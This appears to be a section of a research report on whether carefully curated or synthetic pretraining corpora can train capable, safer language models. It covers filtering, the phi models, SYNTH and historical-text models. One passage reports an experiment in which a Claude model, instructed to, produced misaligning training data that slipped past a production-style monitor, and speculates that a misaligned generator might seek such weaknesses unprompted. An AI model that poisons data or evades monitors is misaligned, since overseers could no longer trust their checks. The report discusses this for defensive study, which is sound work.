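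The makers of DCLM-Baseline, another public collection, skipped the grading and trained a classifier to distinguish ordinary web pages from two sets of good examples: answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply, and a set of instructions with model answers. According to *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), they chose these examples by trying many candidates and checking benchmark results. Their simple classifier beat several more elaborate methods, including scoring by a language model. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) puts DCLM-Baseline at about 3.8 trillion tokens, from a raw web crawl of 240 trillion.

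Such a classifier doesn't simply pick pages that resemble the good examples. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, point out that an ideal classifier would give a document x the score

s(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x))

where the two terms are the probabilities of finding x among the good examples and on the ordinary web. A document therefore also scores well for being unlike the ordinary web. The team trained models of 350 million parameters on smaller and smaller selections. Accuracy on grade-school science questions generally rose, but with most sets of good examples, the models eventually got worse at predicting those examples. Training on the selected web pages could even beat training on the good examples themselves. A library that experts consider excellent is therefore not necessarily the text that teaches a model most.

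### phi-1

The best-known case for quality over quantity is phi-1, a programming model from Microsoft with 1.3 billion parameters. Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Textbooks Are All You Need*, started with over 35 billion tokens of Python code. GPT-4 graded about 100,000 files for their educational value to a beginner, and a classifier trained on those grades cut the collection to about 6 billion tokens. They added just under 1 billion tokens of programming textbooks written by GPT-3.5. They trained the model for about eight passes over these 7 billion tokens, then trained it further (fine-tuned it) on 180 million tokens of exercises, also written by GPT-3.5.

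phi-1 solved 50.6 percent of HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems. StarCoder, a model with 15.5 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training, solved 33.6 percent. By the 6ND rule, phi-1's pretraining took about 4 × 10^20 operations, less than 1/200 of StarCoder's.

Smaller versions, with 350 million parameters, show how much each kind of data contributed. Trained on unfiltered code, the small model levelled off at 12.2 percent on HumanEval, even after about 200 billion tokens. Filtered code raised the score to 17.7 percent with less than half as much training, and adding the textbooks raised it to 20.1 percent. The exercises made the largest difference, taking the small model to 45 percent and the full-size one from 29 to 50.6 percent. Each exercise involves writing a Python function that fits a written description, which is also the format of HumanEval.

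Gunasekar and colleagues acknowledge that phi-1 is limited to Python, lacks knowledge of less common software packages, and does much worse when a prompt contains grammatical mistakes. Training a model on tidy text about a few subjects would likely produce these weaknesses.

### Three corpora on one architecture

Microsoft's next model, phi-1.5, is closer to what a safety-minded developer would want to build, because it covers general knowledge and was trained on almost no web text. Li, Bubeck and colleagues (2023), in *Textbooks Are All You Need II*, trained three models with phi-1's architecture on different corpora:

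- phi-1.5 used about 30 billion tokens, made up of phi-1's data and 20 billion tokens of new synthetic text in the style of textbooks, on 20,000 chosen topics. The only part not written by a model was the 6 billion tokens of filtered code.
- phi-1.5-web-only used 95 billion tokens of filtered web pages and code, with no synthetic text.
- phi-1.5-web used a mixture of about 40 percent web text, 40 percent new synthetic text and 20 percent code.

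The table gives their scores in percent, with Meta's Llama 2 7B, a model more than five times as large, for comparison.

| Test | Synthetic (phi-1.5) | Filtered web only | Both | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense, average of five tests | 64.4 | 52.9 | 64.2 | 62.9 |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 37.6 | 30.9 | 37.9 | 45.3 |
| OpenBookQA, elementary science | 37.2 | 27.4 | 36.0 | 31.4 |
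| HellaSwag, choosing how a passage continues | 47.6 | 47.8 | 48.4 | 57.1 |
| GSM8K, grade-school mathematics | 40.2 | under 3 | 44.6 | 14.6 |
| HumanEval, Python | 34.1 | 17.2 | 41.4 | 12.8 |
| MBPP, Python | 37.7 | 27.3 | 43.5 | 20.8 |

The synthetic corpus helped most with mathematics, which phi-1.5 solved by writing code, and it roughly doubled the HumanEval score. It helped less with broad knowledge. On MMLU, where guessing gives 25 percent, phi-1.5 beat the web-only model by 7 points but trailed Llama 2 by 8. On HellaSwag, which Li and colleagues suggest depends more on memorised knowledge, the synthetic text brought no improvement. A small corpus can apparently teach methods of reasoning well, but not facts it doesn't contain.

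Comparing phi-1.5 with phi-1.5-web, which also trained on web pages, gives a rough idea of what the model lost without them. Phi-1.5 scored about 4 points lower in mathematics and 6 to 7 points lower in programming, with a negligible difference in common sense. These gaps may overstate the loss, because phi-1.5-web trained on 300 billion tokens, counting repeats, and phi-1.5 on only 150 billion. The result is encouraging for a small model, but a model with 1.3 billion parameters has little room for the web knowledge that a larger one could absorb.

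Filtering explains only a small part of phi-1.5's success. Most of the web-only model's text came from a filtered 15 percent of the RefinedWeb dataset, while Falcon-RW-1.3B, a model of the same size, was trained on the full dataset. The web-only model averaged 52.9 percent on the common-sense tests, and Falcon-RW averaged 51.2 percent. Filtering therefore let the developers discard most of the text and still gain slightly, but the large improvements came from adding text written by other language models.

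### The safety tests of phi-1.5

Li and colleagues wrote 86 prompts designed to draw out toxic or biased text and graded the responses by hand. phi-1.5 failed 34 of them (40 percent), Llama 2 7B failed 54, and Falcon-7B failed 50. phi-1.5 passed 47, while the other two passed fewer than 20 each, partly because they more often did not understand the prompt. The team also used ToxiGen, a set of toxic and harmless statements about demographic groups, to check whether models gave the toxic ones a lower probability. They concluded that phi-1.5 was less prone to producing toxic text than some other base models, though not immune to it.

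Another of their examples is closer to the worry that models imitate stories about dangerous AI. The prompt was the beginning of a sentence about the first thing an AI would do after becoming self-aware, following years of taking orders from humans. In Falcon-7B's completion, the AI would "try to kill all of them". In Llama 2's, it would try to figure out what it was. In phi-1.5's, it would try to understand the motives behind its orders, and the text went on to explain theory of mind, the ability to recognise that others have their own thoughts and feelings.

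These results make it plausible that a cleaner corpus produces a better-behaved model, but they're weak evidence of how much better. The AI example is a single completion from each model. The reported counts for the 86 prompts compare phi-1.5 with larger models from other developers, but not with the web-only model, which would have isolated the effect of the corpus. None of the phi models had any safety training, and the advantage might shrink once a developer added it. Also, a model trained on almost no web pages still failed on 40 percent of the prompts.

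### Test-like training data

Critics suspected that the phi models did well because their training data contained benchmark questions or close imitations of them. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) found that training Llama 2 models on reworded test questions raised their scores on the GSM8K benchmark from 28.7 to as much as 95.3 percent.

Benchmark scores can also mislead even when no test data has leaked into training. Li and colleagues write that creating a good synthetic corpus takes "strategic topic selection, and a deep understanding of knowledge gaps". If developers use benchmarks to find those gaps and then generate textbooks to fill them, the model will improve more on the benchmarks than in general.

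Gunasekar and colleagues checked in several ways whether phi-1's HumanEval score came from training exercises that resembled the benchmark. They searched the exercises and HumanEval for shared runs of 13 words and found four matches, all coincidental. They also had a separate team, with no access to the exercises, write 50 unusual programming problems, and used GPT-4 to grade the models' solutions. phi-1 scored 52 percent and StarCoder 51, compared with a 17-point gap on HumanEval. Gunasekar and colleagues call phi-1's score on the new problems significantly higher, but a one-point gap on 50 problems means very little.

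They also deleted exercises that resembled HumanEval problems and repeated the fine-tuning. After they removed about 40 percent of the exercises, phi-1 still solved 45.1 percent of HumanEval, compared with 41.5 percent for StarCoder with a helpful prompt. The breakdown by type of problem is less favourable to phi-1:

| HumanEval problems | phi-1 | phi-1 after the deletion | StarCoder, helpful prompt |
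|---|---|---|---|
| 116 with a similar exercise in the original set | 59.5% | 52.6% | 45.7% |
| 48 without one | 29.2% | 27.1% | 31.2% |

phi-1's whole lead came from problems similar to its exercises. On the others it was about level with StarCoder, which is still remarkable for a model with a twelfth of the parameters and far less training. Better data really did save a great deal of compute here, but HumanEval exaggerated how capable the resulting model was.

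The best outside evidence on the phi family comes from a new mathematics test called GSM1k. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes the test's 1,205 problems, which people wrote in the style of GSM8K without help from language models. Annotators shown one new problem mixed with four old ones picked out the new one 22 percent of the time, barely better than chance. People working under a time limit solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old ones, so the new test wasn't harder.

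Almost every phi model did worse on the new problems. The score of phi-2, the successor to phi-1.5, dropped by 6 percent, while leading models such as GPT-4 and Claude showed little or no drop. The original benchmark had somewhat overstated phi-2's ability, but phi-2 still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which has over 25 times as many parameters.

Zhang and colleagues doubt that leaked questions fully explain the drops across the models they tested. The models with the largest drops tended to assign the old test questions a higher probability, a sign of memorisation, but the correlation was modest. They suggest that some developers may have collected training data similar to the benchmark, or chosen the version of a model that scored best on it. Microsoft later tightened its checks for leaked questions when developing phi-4. The *Phi-4 Technical Report*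 (2024) presents results on mathematics competitions held in November 2024, where phi-4 outscored much larger models. These results convincingly address the concern for phi-4's mathematics, but they don't show how much test-like data helped the earlier models.

### Where strict selection stops paying

Strict selection works best when compute is scarce. A developer with only enough compute to train on a small part of the web should pick the best part. With more compute, the best text runs out, and the developer has to choose between repeating it and adding worse text.

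*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) showed that filtering can help in a short training run and hurt in a longer one. The experiments used models that match images to captions. They started with 128 million image-caption pairs and used a popular filter to keep the best 10 percent. When training covered 128 million examples, counting repeats, the filtered set beat the unfiltered one by 7.5 percentage points. Beyond about 450 million examples, the unfiltered set was better. By then the model had trained on each filtered pair more than 30 times, and further repeats helped less than new pairs of lower quality.

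Later work found a similar shift in language models, even without any repetition. The team behind *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* ranked web documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and kept the top 3, 10, 30 or 100 percent. The best share rose from 3 percent at 10^20 operations to 30 percent at 10^23. Larger models, it seems, can learn from messier and more varied text that small models can't use well. The team fitted the trend with

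best percentage to keep = 4 × 10^−5 × C^0.25

where C is the number of training operations. At 10^25 operations, roughly the compute of DeepSeek's run, the formula gives about 70 percent, and it reaches 100 percent at about 4 × 10^25. Those budgets are far beyond the team's experiments, so the exact figures mean little. The shift was also much slower when the team trained a model of fixed size for longer, as developers now usually do. Still, the trend is bad news for a small corpus. The main collection in these experiments held 6.3 trillion tokens, so a developer who kept only 100 billion would be keeping 1.6 percent, which is stricter than any setting the team tried.

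That collection had already been through basic cleaning, which removes gibberish and badly extracted pages. Mohri and colleagues asked whether even basic cleaning eventually does more harm than good. They took 670 million tokens of raw web text, applied five filters of varying strictness, and trained models on each version until more training stopped helping or they ran out of compute. For models of 330 million parameters or more, the raw text eventually beat all five filtered versions, including DCLM-Baseline, which kept only 2.1 percent of it. For the smallest model, with 15 million parameters, the strictest selection was the only one that raw text showed any sign of beating.

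As the collection grows, raw text needs much more training to overtake cleaned text. For a model with 1 billion parameters, raw text overtook text with RefinedWeb's basic cleaning after about one epoch on 670 million tokens, three on 2 billion and ten on 10 billion. Extrapolating to the full 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that raw text would overtake cleaned text at about 10^30 operations. They put the largest current pretraining runs at about 5 × 10^26, some 2,000 times smaller, and cite a forecast that runs will reach 10^29 by 2030.

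The two estimates of the crossover are so far apart because they concern different amounts of filtering. Removing obvious rubbish still helps and probably will for years. Discarding most of the reasonably clean text already looks like a mistake for a developer with a very large compute budget, and a corpus of only approved text would discard far more.

Mohri and colleagues also found that even very bad text does little harm to a large model. They added web pages with the words in random order, up to eight times as much as the normal text. This made the smallest model worse. But a model with 330 million parameters eventually did better with most amounts of scrambled text than with none, probably because a scrambled sentence about the capital of France still puts "France" and "Paris" together. Confidently false text would be more harmful, but when the team checked web pages related to exam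 questions, pages supporting the right answer outnumbered those contradicting it by more than ten to one.

In the experiments on matching data to benchmarks, the best selection method reached the same average score as unfiltered text with 4.7 times less compute. It needed 10.4 times less on easy science questions but only 1.8 times less on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. Under the Chinchilla rule, the best number of tokens grows with the square root of compute, so 4.7 times the compute corresponds to about 2.2 times the text. If that gain carried over in full to 100 billion tokens repeated for 16 epochs, they would be worth roughly 2.3 trillion tokens, or 7 percent of DeepSeek's 33 trillion.

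Even this is generous, because rivals select their text too, and only an advantage over their selection would count. The 4.7-fold saving also came from choosing text to suit the tests. On 39 other benchmarks, the model trained on that text scored 44.2 percent, compared with 46.3 percent for one trained on the DCLM selection. Selecting text for harmlessness would probably improve capability less than selecting purely for capability.

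Rivals can also repeat their best text within a larger web mixture. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* that mathematical text was worth using about five times in such a mixture, and that code, Wikipedia and medical text were worth using fewer times. A developer who admits only approved text needs a substitute for the web pages, and could have another language model write it, as was done for the phi models.

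## Whether synthetic text can fill out a small corpus

The three main ways to get training text from a language model are to have it write from a list of topics, rewrite existing documents, or expand a small set of seed documents into many questions, answers and exercises. For a curated corpus, the source of the facts matters most. A model given only a topic has to rely on what it learned in training, while a model given a document can take its facts from that document, which a reviewer may already have approved.

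For Cosmopedia, an open imitation of the phi-1.5 corpus, Mixtral 8x7B wrote more than 39 million textbooks, blog posts and stories on assigned topics. *BeyondWeb* (2025), from the data-curation company DatologyAI, compares this approach with asking a smaller model to summarise web pages. A model with 1 billion parameters averaged 47.1 percent on 14 benchmarks when half its training text came from Cosmopedia, 46.7 percent when half was summaries, and 45.5 percent when it trained twice on the web text alone. Most of Cosmopedia's benefit apparently came from packing information more densely, which a developer can also do by rewriting approved documents.

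### How SYNTH expands an encyclopedia

The closest existing example of a small approved corpus is SYNTH, which the French company Pleias used to train a family of small models called Baguettotron. SYNTH contains almost 80 billion tokens of synthetic text, generated mainly from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. About 50,000 of these are on a list of "vital" articles that Wikipedia's volunteers maintain, and Pleias added others on law, medicine and chemistry. In its announcement, *SYNTH* (2025), Pleias justifies the design by its efficiency and open licensing. A developer concerned with safety could follow the same procedure with different source texts.

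The seeds total about 80 million tokens, as much text as 800 books, and the finished corpus is a thousand times longer. One person could read all the seeds in about two working years, so a small team could approve every seed.

*It's All Training* (2026) sets out the main pipeline, which is meant to teach the model facts:

1. Pleias fine-tunes two generators on examples from a leading language model. One, based on Google's Gemma 3 12B, learns to write questions, and the other learns to answer them.
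2. Software divides the articles into passages. The 10,000 most important articles contribute every section, and the other vital articles only their opening summary.
3. The first generator goes over each passage 100 times, writing questions. The software randomly sets the language, difficulty, style and type of user each time, because a generator without such constraints soon repeats itself.
4. A search tool finds the most similar passage elsewhere in the collection, so that an answer can connect two subjects.
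5. The second generator receives the question and both passages, then writes a chain of reasoning and an answer.

For a fifth of the questions, the right response is to refuse, correct the user or hedge. Without these examples, the model would learn to answer every question confidently. Other pipelines produce arithmetic problems, stories, editing tasks and multiple-choice questions. Because the corpus already teaches the model to follow instructions, Pleias skipped the later training stages that other developers use. It also left out code, which would have taken too much extra engineering.

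### What the Baguettotron scores show

The first Baguettotron has 321 million parameters and trained on 200 billion tokens, about two and a half passes over SYNTH. The model card, Pleias' *Baguettotron*, reports performance close to that of Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B, which has almost twice as many parameters. *It's All Training* tests newer versions more broadly. They trailed Qwen3-0.6B by 4.7 points on 22 multiple-choice benchmarks and by 0.7 points on eight open-ended ones, after training on a small fraction as much text as Qwen3-0.6B. They lagged furthest on benchmarks that reward broad web knowledge, which the paper attributes to the limited seeds.

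Pleias also trained the same 594-million-parameter design on two ordinary collections, English Wikipedia (repeated about 17 times) and a set of educational PDFs, with about the same number of training tokens. It then briefly trained both models to answer questions. The SYNTH model still beat them by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice benchmarks and 11 to 14 points on open-ended ones.

Part of that lead probably comes from training on questions and answers, which make up most of SYNTH. The other two models had only about 100 million tokens of such training, repeated three times. They still scored no better than chance on MMLU, the exam benchmark, so their scores in that format may understate what they had learned.

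An outside test got the opposite result. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on each of eight existing datasets and averaged its scores on 12 benchmarks. They scored each model by comparing the probabilities it gave to the possible answers, a method that doesn't require the model to have learned a question-and-answer format. SYNTH scored 10.0, below the DCLM web collection at 13.8 and highly rated FineWeb pages at 11.8, but above low-rated FineWeb pages at 8.8. The test was unfavourable to SYNTH because training lasted only 21 billion tokens, about a quarter of the corpus, and the scoring gave the model no chance to write out its reasoning first. Together, the two results suggest that SYNTH is an efficient way to produce a small assistant, but they don't establish that it teaches knowledge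 or language better than good web pages do.

The models are also too small to show how much capability is lost by having so few seeds. *It's All Training* cites an estimate that a model can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. At four bytes a token, 80 million tokens of seed text amount to 2.6 billion bits, which by that estimate a model with about 1.3 billion parameters could store word for word. Since text compresses well, a smaller model could store the facts in the seeds. A 321-million-parameter model may have little room for anything beyond an encyclopedia, but a 70-billion-parameter model would have plenty of room left, which more questions about the same articles would not fill.

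*SYNTH* concedes that fully synthetic training will not yet produce anything like a home-made GPT-5. Another small model, *Nautile-370M* (2026), was first trained on about 350 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, which its developers used for broad factual coverage, and only then on SYNTH.

### Training without web text at 13 billion parameters

Microsoft tried leaving out web text at a much larger scale while developing phi-4. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* describes a 13-billion-parameter model that trained only on synthetic text, making more than 20 passes over each source. Another version trained on text that was half web rewrites, which stay close to the content of filtered web pages. The table shows how many points each gained or lost compared with phi-3-medium, Microsoft's previous model of similar size, which trained on both web and synthetic text.

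| Test | Synthetic text only | Half web rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions | +0.8 | +0.3 |
| MMLU-Pro, harder exam questions | +4.0 | +4.1 |
| GSM8K, grade-school mathematics | +2.2 | +1.8 |
| MATH, competition mathematics | +4.9 | +8.1 |
| HumanEval, Python | +12.1 | +13.3 |
| MBPP, Python | +5.0 | +7.6 |
| ARC-Challenge, science | 0.0 | +3.0 |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | −14.8 | −7.7 |

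The report suggests that synthetic text is good for teaching reasoning because its steps are easier for a model to follow. In generated text, a model chose each token based on the tokens before it. A person writing up a mathematics problem may instead put the answer first, having worked it out elsewhere, and a model can't easily predict an answer before the steps that lead to it.

However, synthetic text can leave out facts, as phi-1.5 had already suggested. Adding rewrites of web pages roughly halved the loss on TriviaQA, which suggests that the web pages contained facts missing from the other synthetic text. The report also says that models trained only on synthetic text made up more facts.

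The experiment probably understates how much capability a model loses without web data. phi-3-medium had trained on an older set of synthetic text, so some of the gains over it must come from improvements to that text. The synthetic text was also seeded with web pages, books and code. A developer restricted to a small library would have far fewer seeds, and would probably lose more than 14.8 points on general knowledge.

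Repetition did surprisingly little harm. Scores kept improving through all 20 passes. In shorter runs, 12 passes over the synthetic text led to better MMLU scores than four passes with fresh web text filling the rest of the run. These results are encouraging for a developer who expects to reuse a corpus many times, although they did not come from controlled tests of overfitting.

For phi-4 itself, Microsoft went back to including web text. The final model has 14 billion parameters and trained on about 10 trillion tokens.

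| Source | Share of training | Unique tokens | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic text | 40% | 290 billion | 13.8 |
| Web rewrites | 15% | 290 billion | 5.2 |
| Filtered web pages | 15% | 1.3 trillion | 1.2 |
| Code, partly synthetic | 20% | 820 billion | 2.4 |
| Academic papers, books and other acquired text | 10% | 580 billion | 1.7 |

Filtered web pages make up 15 percent of the training tokens but 40 percent of the unique tokens. Microsoft chose this mixture after comparing alternatives in shorter runs. A mixture with more synthetic text and no filtered web pages scored 0.8 points higher than the final one on average across eight tests, but 3.0 points lower on TriviaQA. Replacing the web rewrites with more filtered web pages raised TriviaQA by 6.9 points and left the average unchanged. Microsoft accepted a slightly lower average to keep more general knowledge, and found that later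 training mostly closed the gap in the average.

Even phi-4, the best-known model built around synthetic text, used about 3.3 trillion unique tokens, 33 times as many as a million books would provide.

### Rewriting a corpus instead of repeating it

A developer with a fixed library can train on it repeatedly or have a language model rewrite it. *BeyondWeb* compares the two using 10 billion tokens of high-quality web text and a model with 1 billion parameters. Two passes over the original text gave an average accuracy of 45.5 percent, while one pass over the original and one over a rewritten version gave 49.2 percent. Doubling the original text to 20 billion tokens gave 46.2 percent, so rewriting raised accuracy more than adding real text did, at least for a small model in a short run.

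In the paper's larger headline claim, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on a mixture with 40 percent synthetic text needed 23 billion tokens to match the accuracy of one trained on 180 billion tokens of web text, a 7.7-fold saving. But the web text was RedPajama, which is lightly filtered, while the rewritten documents came from a carefully selected part of DCLM, so the saving combines the effects of selection and rewriting. DatologyAI also sells this kind of curation.

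Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, and measured loss on varied held-out text. Training only on rewritten web pages was no faster than training on the originals, and training only on generated textbooks was notably worse. But when there was plenty of data, a mixture of one-third rewritten pages and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than web text alone. The web text was again unfiltered, so a developer could probably get part of that gain by filtering it.

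Niklaus and colleagues also found that mixing helps, though they are more positive about synthetic text alone. They had a generator rewrite highly rated FineWeb pages in four formats, then trained models either on the rewrites alone or on an equal mix of rewrites and original pages. Training on the original pages alone gave a score of 11.8.

| Format of the rewrites | Rewrites only | Half rewrites, half originals |
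|---|---|---|
| Mathematical word problems | 15.2 | 15.3 |
| Tables with a question | 13.7 | 14.8 |
| Frequently asked questions | 13.1 | 14.5 |
| Tutorials | 12.3 | 14.3 |

All four sets of rewrites gave better results than the pages they came from, and adding original pages improved the results every time. Most of the extra improvement was on tests of everyday language and common sense, where rewrites alone did poorly. A developer who admits only approved text could still get this benefit, because the original pages came from the same collection as the pages that were rewritten, and an approved library could supply both.

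The studies disagree about how much synthetic text to use. Kang and colleagues got the lowest loss with about 30 percent rewritten text, while Niklaus and colleagues got the highest benchmark scores with 60 to 80 percent. They may disagree because they measured different things. Rewriting pages as questions and tables makes training text more like a benchmark and less like the ordinary prose that Kang and colleagues used to measure loss. Niklaus and colleagues acknowledge that some of their gain may come from this similarity to benchmarks. Their table format raised scores on SQuAD, a reading test, by almost 19 points over DCLM, but lowered scores on HellaSwag.

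None of the three studies found that a developer needs a very large generator. Kang and colleagues found that a generator with 8 billion parameters produced better training text than one with 3 billion, but one with 70 billion did no better. Improvement slowed at 3 billion parameters in *BeyondWeb* and at about 1 billion in most of Niklaus and colleagues' tests. The variety of the generated text seems to matter more than the size of the generator. When Niklaus and colleagues asked a Qwen 3 generator for word problems, 7,619 of its 10,000 outputs began identically. SmolLM2, a generator of similar size, left many solutions unfinished, but its text was more varied and models trained on it performed better.

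Synthetic text is cheap to produce with a small model. Niklaus and colleagues generated 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 GPU-hours on NVIDIA H100 chips. At that rate, 33 trillion tokens would take about a million GPU-hours, or $3 million if an hour costs $3. At Dearnaley's prices, which cover a much more capable model and repeated checking, the same amount of text would cost about $1.2 billion. A developer who wants careful checking would pay more than $3 million, though probably much less than the cost of training a leading model.

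### The generator's own training

Every generator in these experiments learned to write from a large and mostly unrestricted corpus. Synthetic training appears to need little compute partly because the reported figures leave out that earlier training. *SYNTH* reports that the final training runs took less than 1,000 hours on H100 chips and that the whole project took 20,000. Neither figure includes the compute that Google, Alibaba and others used to train the models behind the generators. A developer can use an existing generator without repeating that training, but only for as long as somebody keeps training models on the web.

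Borrowing ability from another model also becomes harder near the frontier. *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that a model trained on another model's text improves quickly but soon levels off at about the other's ability. phi-4 is a partial exception. It beat GPT-4o, its main teacher, by 5.5 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and by 5.8 points on MATH. But on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, phi-4 scored 3.0 percent and GPT-4o scored 39.4 percent, though later training to discourage guessing may have lowered phi-4's score. So a student model can surpass its teacher at reasoning while knowing far fewer facts. A developer who wanted the most capable model in the world would probably also have to train an unrestricted model to generate the text, and keep that model secure.

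An unrestricted generator can also add knowledge that no reviewer has approved. In another *BeyondWeb* experiment, a generator read part of each document and wrote a continuation. Training on the real text and these continuations worked as well as training on twice as much real text. *BeyondWeb* warns that the generator had trained on much more text than the model in the experiment and may have added its own knowledge. That would improve capability but defeat the purpose of a corpus that leaves out dangerous knowledge. Asking the generator to stay close to an approved document, as Pleias does, should reduce this risk but not eliminate it.

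Yang and colleagues avoid relying on a generator trained on outside data by training one on the restricted corpus itself. They first pretrain a model on the corpus, then search for pairs of documents on related subjects, such as a research paper and the code that implements it. They train the model further to write the second document of each pair when given the first. The model then writes new related documents for the whole corpus, and they train a new model from scratch on the original and generated text together.

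The experiments used models with 3 billion parameters. In the larger experiment, the restricted corpus had 50 billion tokens, half the size of the million-book library. A model trained on 20 repetitions of this corpus averaged 55.4 percent accuracy on six question-answering benchmarks, while a model with the same training budget and 482 billion unique tokens averaged 57.1 percent. Adding generated text to the restricted corpus raised the average to 56.2 percent, closing almost half of the gap. In a smaller experiment, which compared a restricted corpus of 10 billion tokens with one of 200 billion, adding generated text closed 42 percent of a wider gap.

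This is some of the best evidence on how much capability is lost by training on a small corpus, because the models trained on the same number of tokens, without text from an outside generator. A loss of 1.7 points is modest, and bootstrapping cut it to 0.9. However, the restricted corpus was a random sample of the larger one, so it still covered a little of everything, whereas a library of approved books would have systematic gaps. Scores on several of the benchmarks had also mostly stopped improving with extra data, and the comparison leaves out the computing needed to build the generator and produce its text.

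An automated check found factual errors in 15.1 percent of the generated documents in the smaller experiment and 8.7 percent in the larger one, compared with 1.8 percent of real documents. A reviewer may therefore reject what a generator writes even if it was trained on approved text. A strict developer would also need the tool that finds related documents to have been trained only on approved text.

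A less demanding option would be to train a small generator on approved text and use it only for rewriting. A 100-billion-token library would give a 1-billion-parameter model 100 tokens per parameter, five times the Chinchilla ratio. Niklaus and colleagues got good results with small generators, but those had been trained on ordinary web text, and it's unclear how much their rewriting ability depended on that training.

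### Inspecting the generated text

A borrowed generator might also pass on unwanted traits, such as a tendency to deceive or flatter, and there is some evidence that model-written text is especially likely to do this. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes work by Vetter and colleagues on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. They traced the internal features involved back to pretraining documents. Phrasing typical of language models, or a synthetic format of instructions and responses, appeared to help carry those features over into misaligned behaviour. Almost all the text in a corpus like SYNTH has both properties.

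A developer can inspect generated text before training on it. Pleias keeps a record of the seed behind each piece of text, so a reviewer can compare a suspicious claim with its source. An automated rater gave SYNTH the highest safety rating, equal to Wikipedia's. People could not read all 80 billion tokens, but they could audit a random sample, as Young proposes, and use software to check the rest.

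Inspection works well for false statements and recipes for weapons, which a reviewer can recognise on the page. It is less reliable for traits that a model might pick up from the data. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes an October 2026 Anthropic experiment in which a Claude model was told to produce data that would misalign a small research model and still pass a monitor resembling Anthropic's production ones. Claude succeeded after enough attempts. A developer can therefore approve every document in a dataset and still end up with a misaligned model.

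The experiment was deliberately one-sided, because Claude was told to cause harm and could practise against the monitor. An ordinary generator rewriting encyclopedia articles is not searching for weaknesses in the screening. Anthropic also uses the monitor as only one of several defences. The result is most worrying for a developer who suspects that the generator may be misaligned, because a capable generator might look for such weaknesses without being told to. For a well-behaved generator, the result mainly shows that passing inspection is weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

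Better inspection of training data may help somewhat. In *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), an AI auditor reads a dataset before training and estimates how strongly it pushes a model towards particular kinds of misbehaviour. These estimates helped a classifier remove problematic data more accurately. When the researchers used the estimates to edit real data for later stages of training, models often gave fewer misaligned answers on a multiple-choice test, but it was unclear whether the models' behaviour improved.

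## What a model loses when whole areas of text are left out

Several groups have left large parts of the web out of a training corpus for reasons unrelated to safety. Some excluded everything written after a certain year. Others excluded copyrighted text, or text from websites whose owners object to AI training. Their models give an idea of how much capability a model might lose under a safety restriction.

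A restricted corpus can hurt a model in three ways. The model may lack facts, such as the structure of DNA. It may lack practice at a skill, such as programming. Or the remaining text may be noisier, for example because it comes from poor scans of old books. A developer who builds an approved library from clean digital text would avoid the noise but would still face missing facts and skills.

### A model with no text after 1930

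The best controlled comparison comes from talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained it on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They also trained a twin with the same architecture and compute on FineWeb, a large collection of modern web pages. Each run took about 2 × 10^22 operations by the 6ND rule. Because the compute was equal, the comparison isolates the effect of the kind of text. It leaves out the further loss in capability that would come from having only 260 billion tokens when rivals have tens of trillions.

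The two models did about equally well on tests of core language understanding and numeracy, but talkie did worse on tests of knowledge. Many of the test questions concern things that nobody could have known in 1930, so talkie's corpus could not have contained them. When the team removed those questions, the gap between the models roughly halved.

Levine and colleagues suspect the rest comes from poor scanning and a different mix of subjects, but they don't estimate the share of each. All the text was scanned from paper, and the conversion software makes many mistakes. In one copy of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, the Emerald City became the "Emerald Cit4". To measure the damage, the team trained models on scanned and human-typed versions of the same old texts. For the same compute, the scanned text gave 30 percent of the performance of the typed text. Simple automatic cleaning raised this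 to about 70 percent.

If 70 percent efficiency is equivalent to having 70 percent as much clean text, the Chinchilla formula with its original constants predicts that scanning errors raise talkie's loss by about 0.03. That is about a seventh of the reduction it predicts from training talkie on 33 trillion tokens instead of 260 billion. By this rough estimate, scanning errors matter, but much less than the shortage of text.

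The training data of a second historical model, TypewriterLM, is closer to the library of vetted books that a cautious developer might build. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained it for 2.6 epochs on 54 billion tokens published from 1700 to 1913, nearly 98 percent of them from books in Harvard's library collections. They compared it with talkie and two models trained on modern text. The table gives accuracy in percent, and guessing would score about 25 on each test.

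| Model | Parameters | ARC-Easy, science | ARC-Challenge, harder science | HellaSwag, continuing a passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM, text to 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3 | 27.9 | 36.1 |
| talkie, text to 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8 | 35.6 | 49.8 |
| GPT-2 XL, from 2019 | 1.6 billion | 50.8 | 28.2 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, from 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4 | 51.6 | 65.9 |

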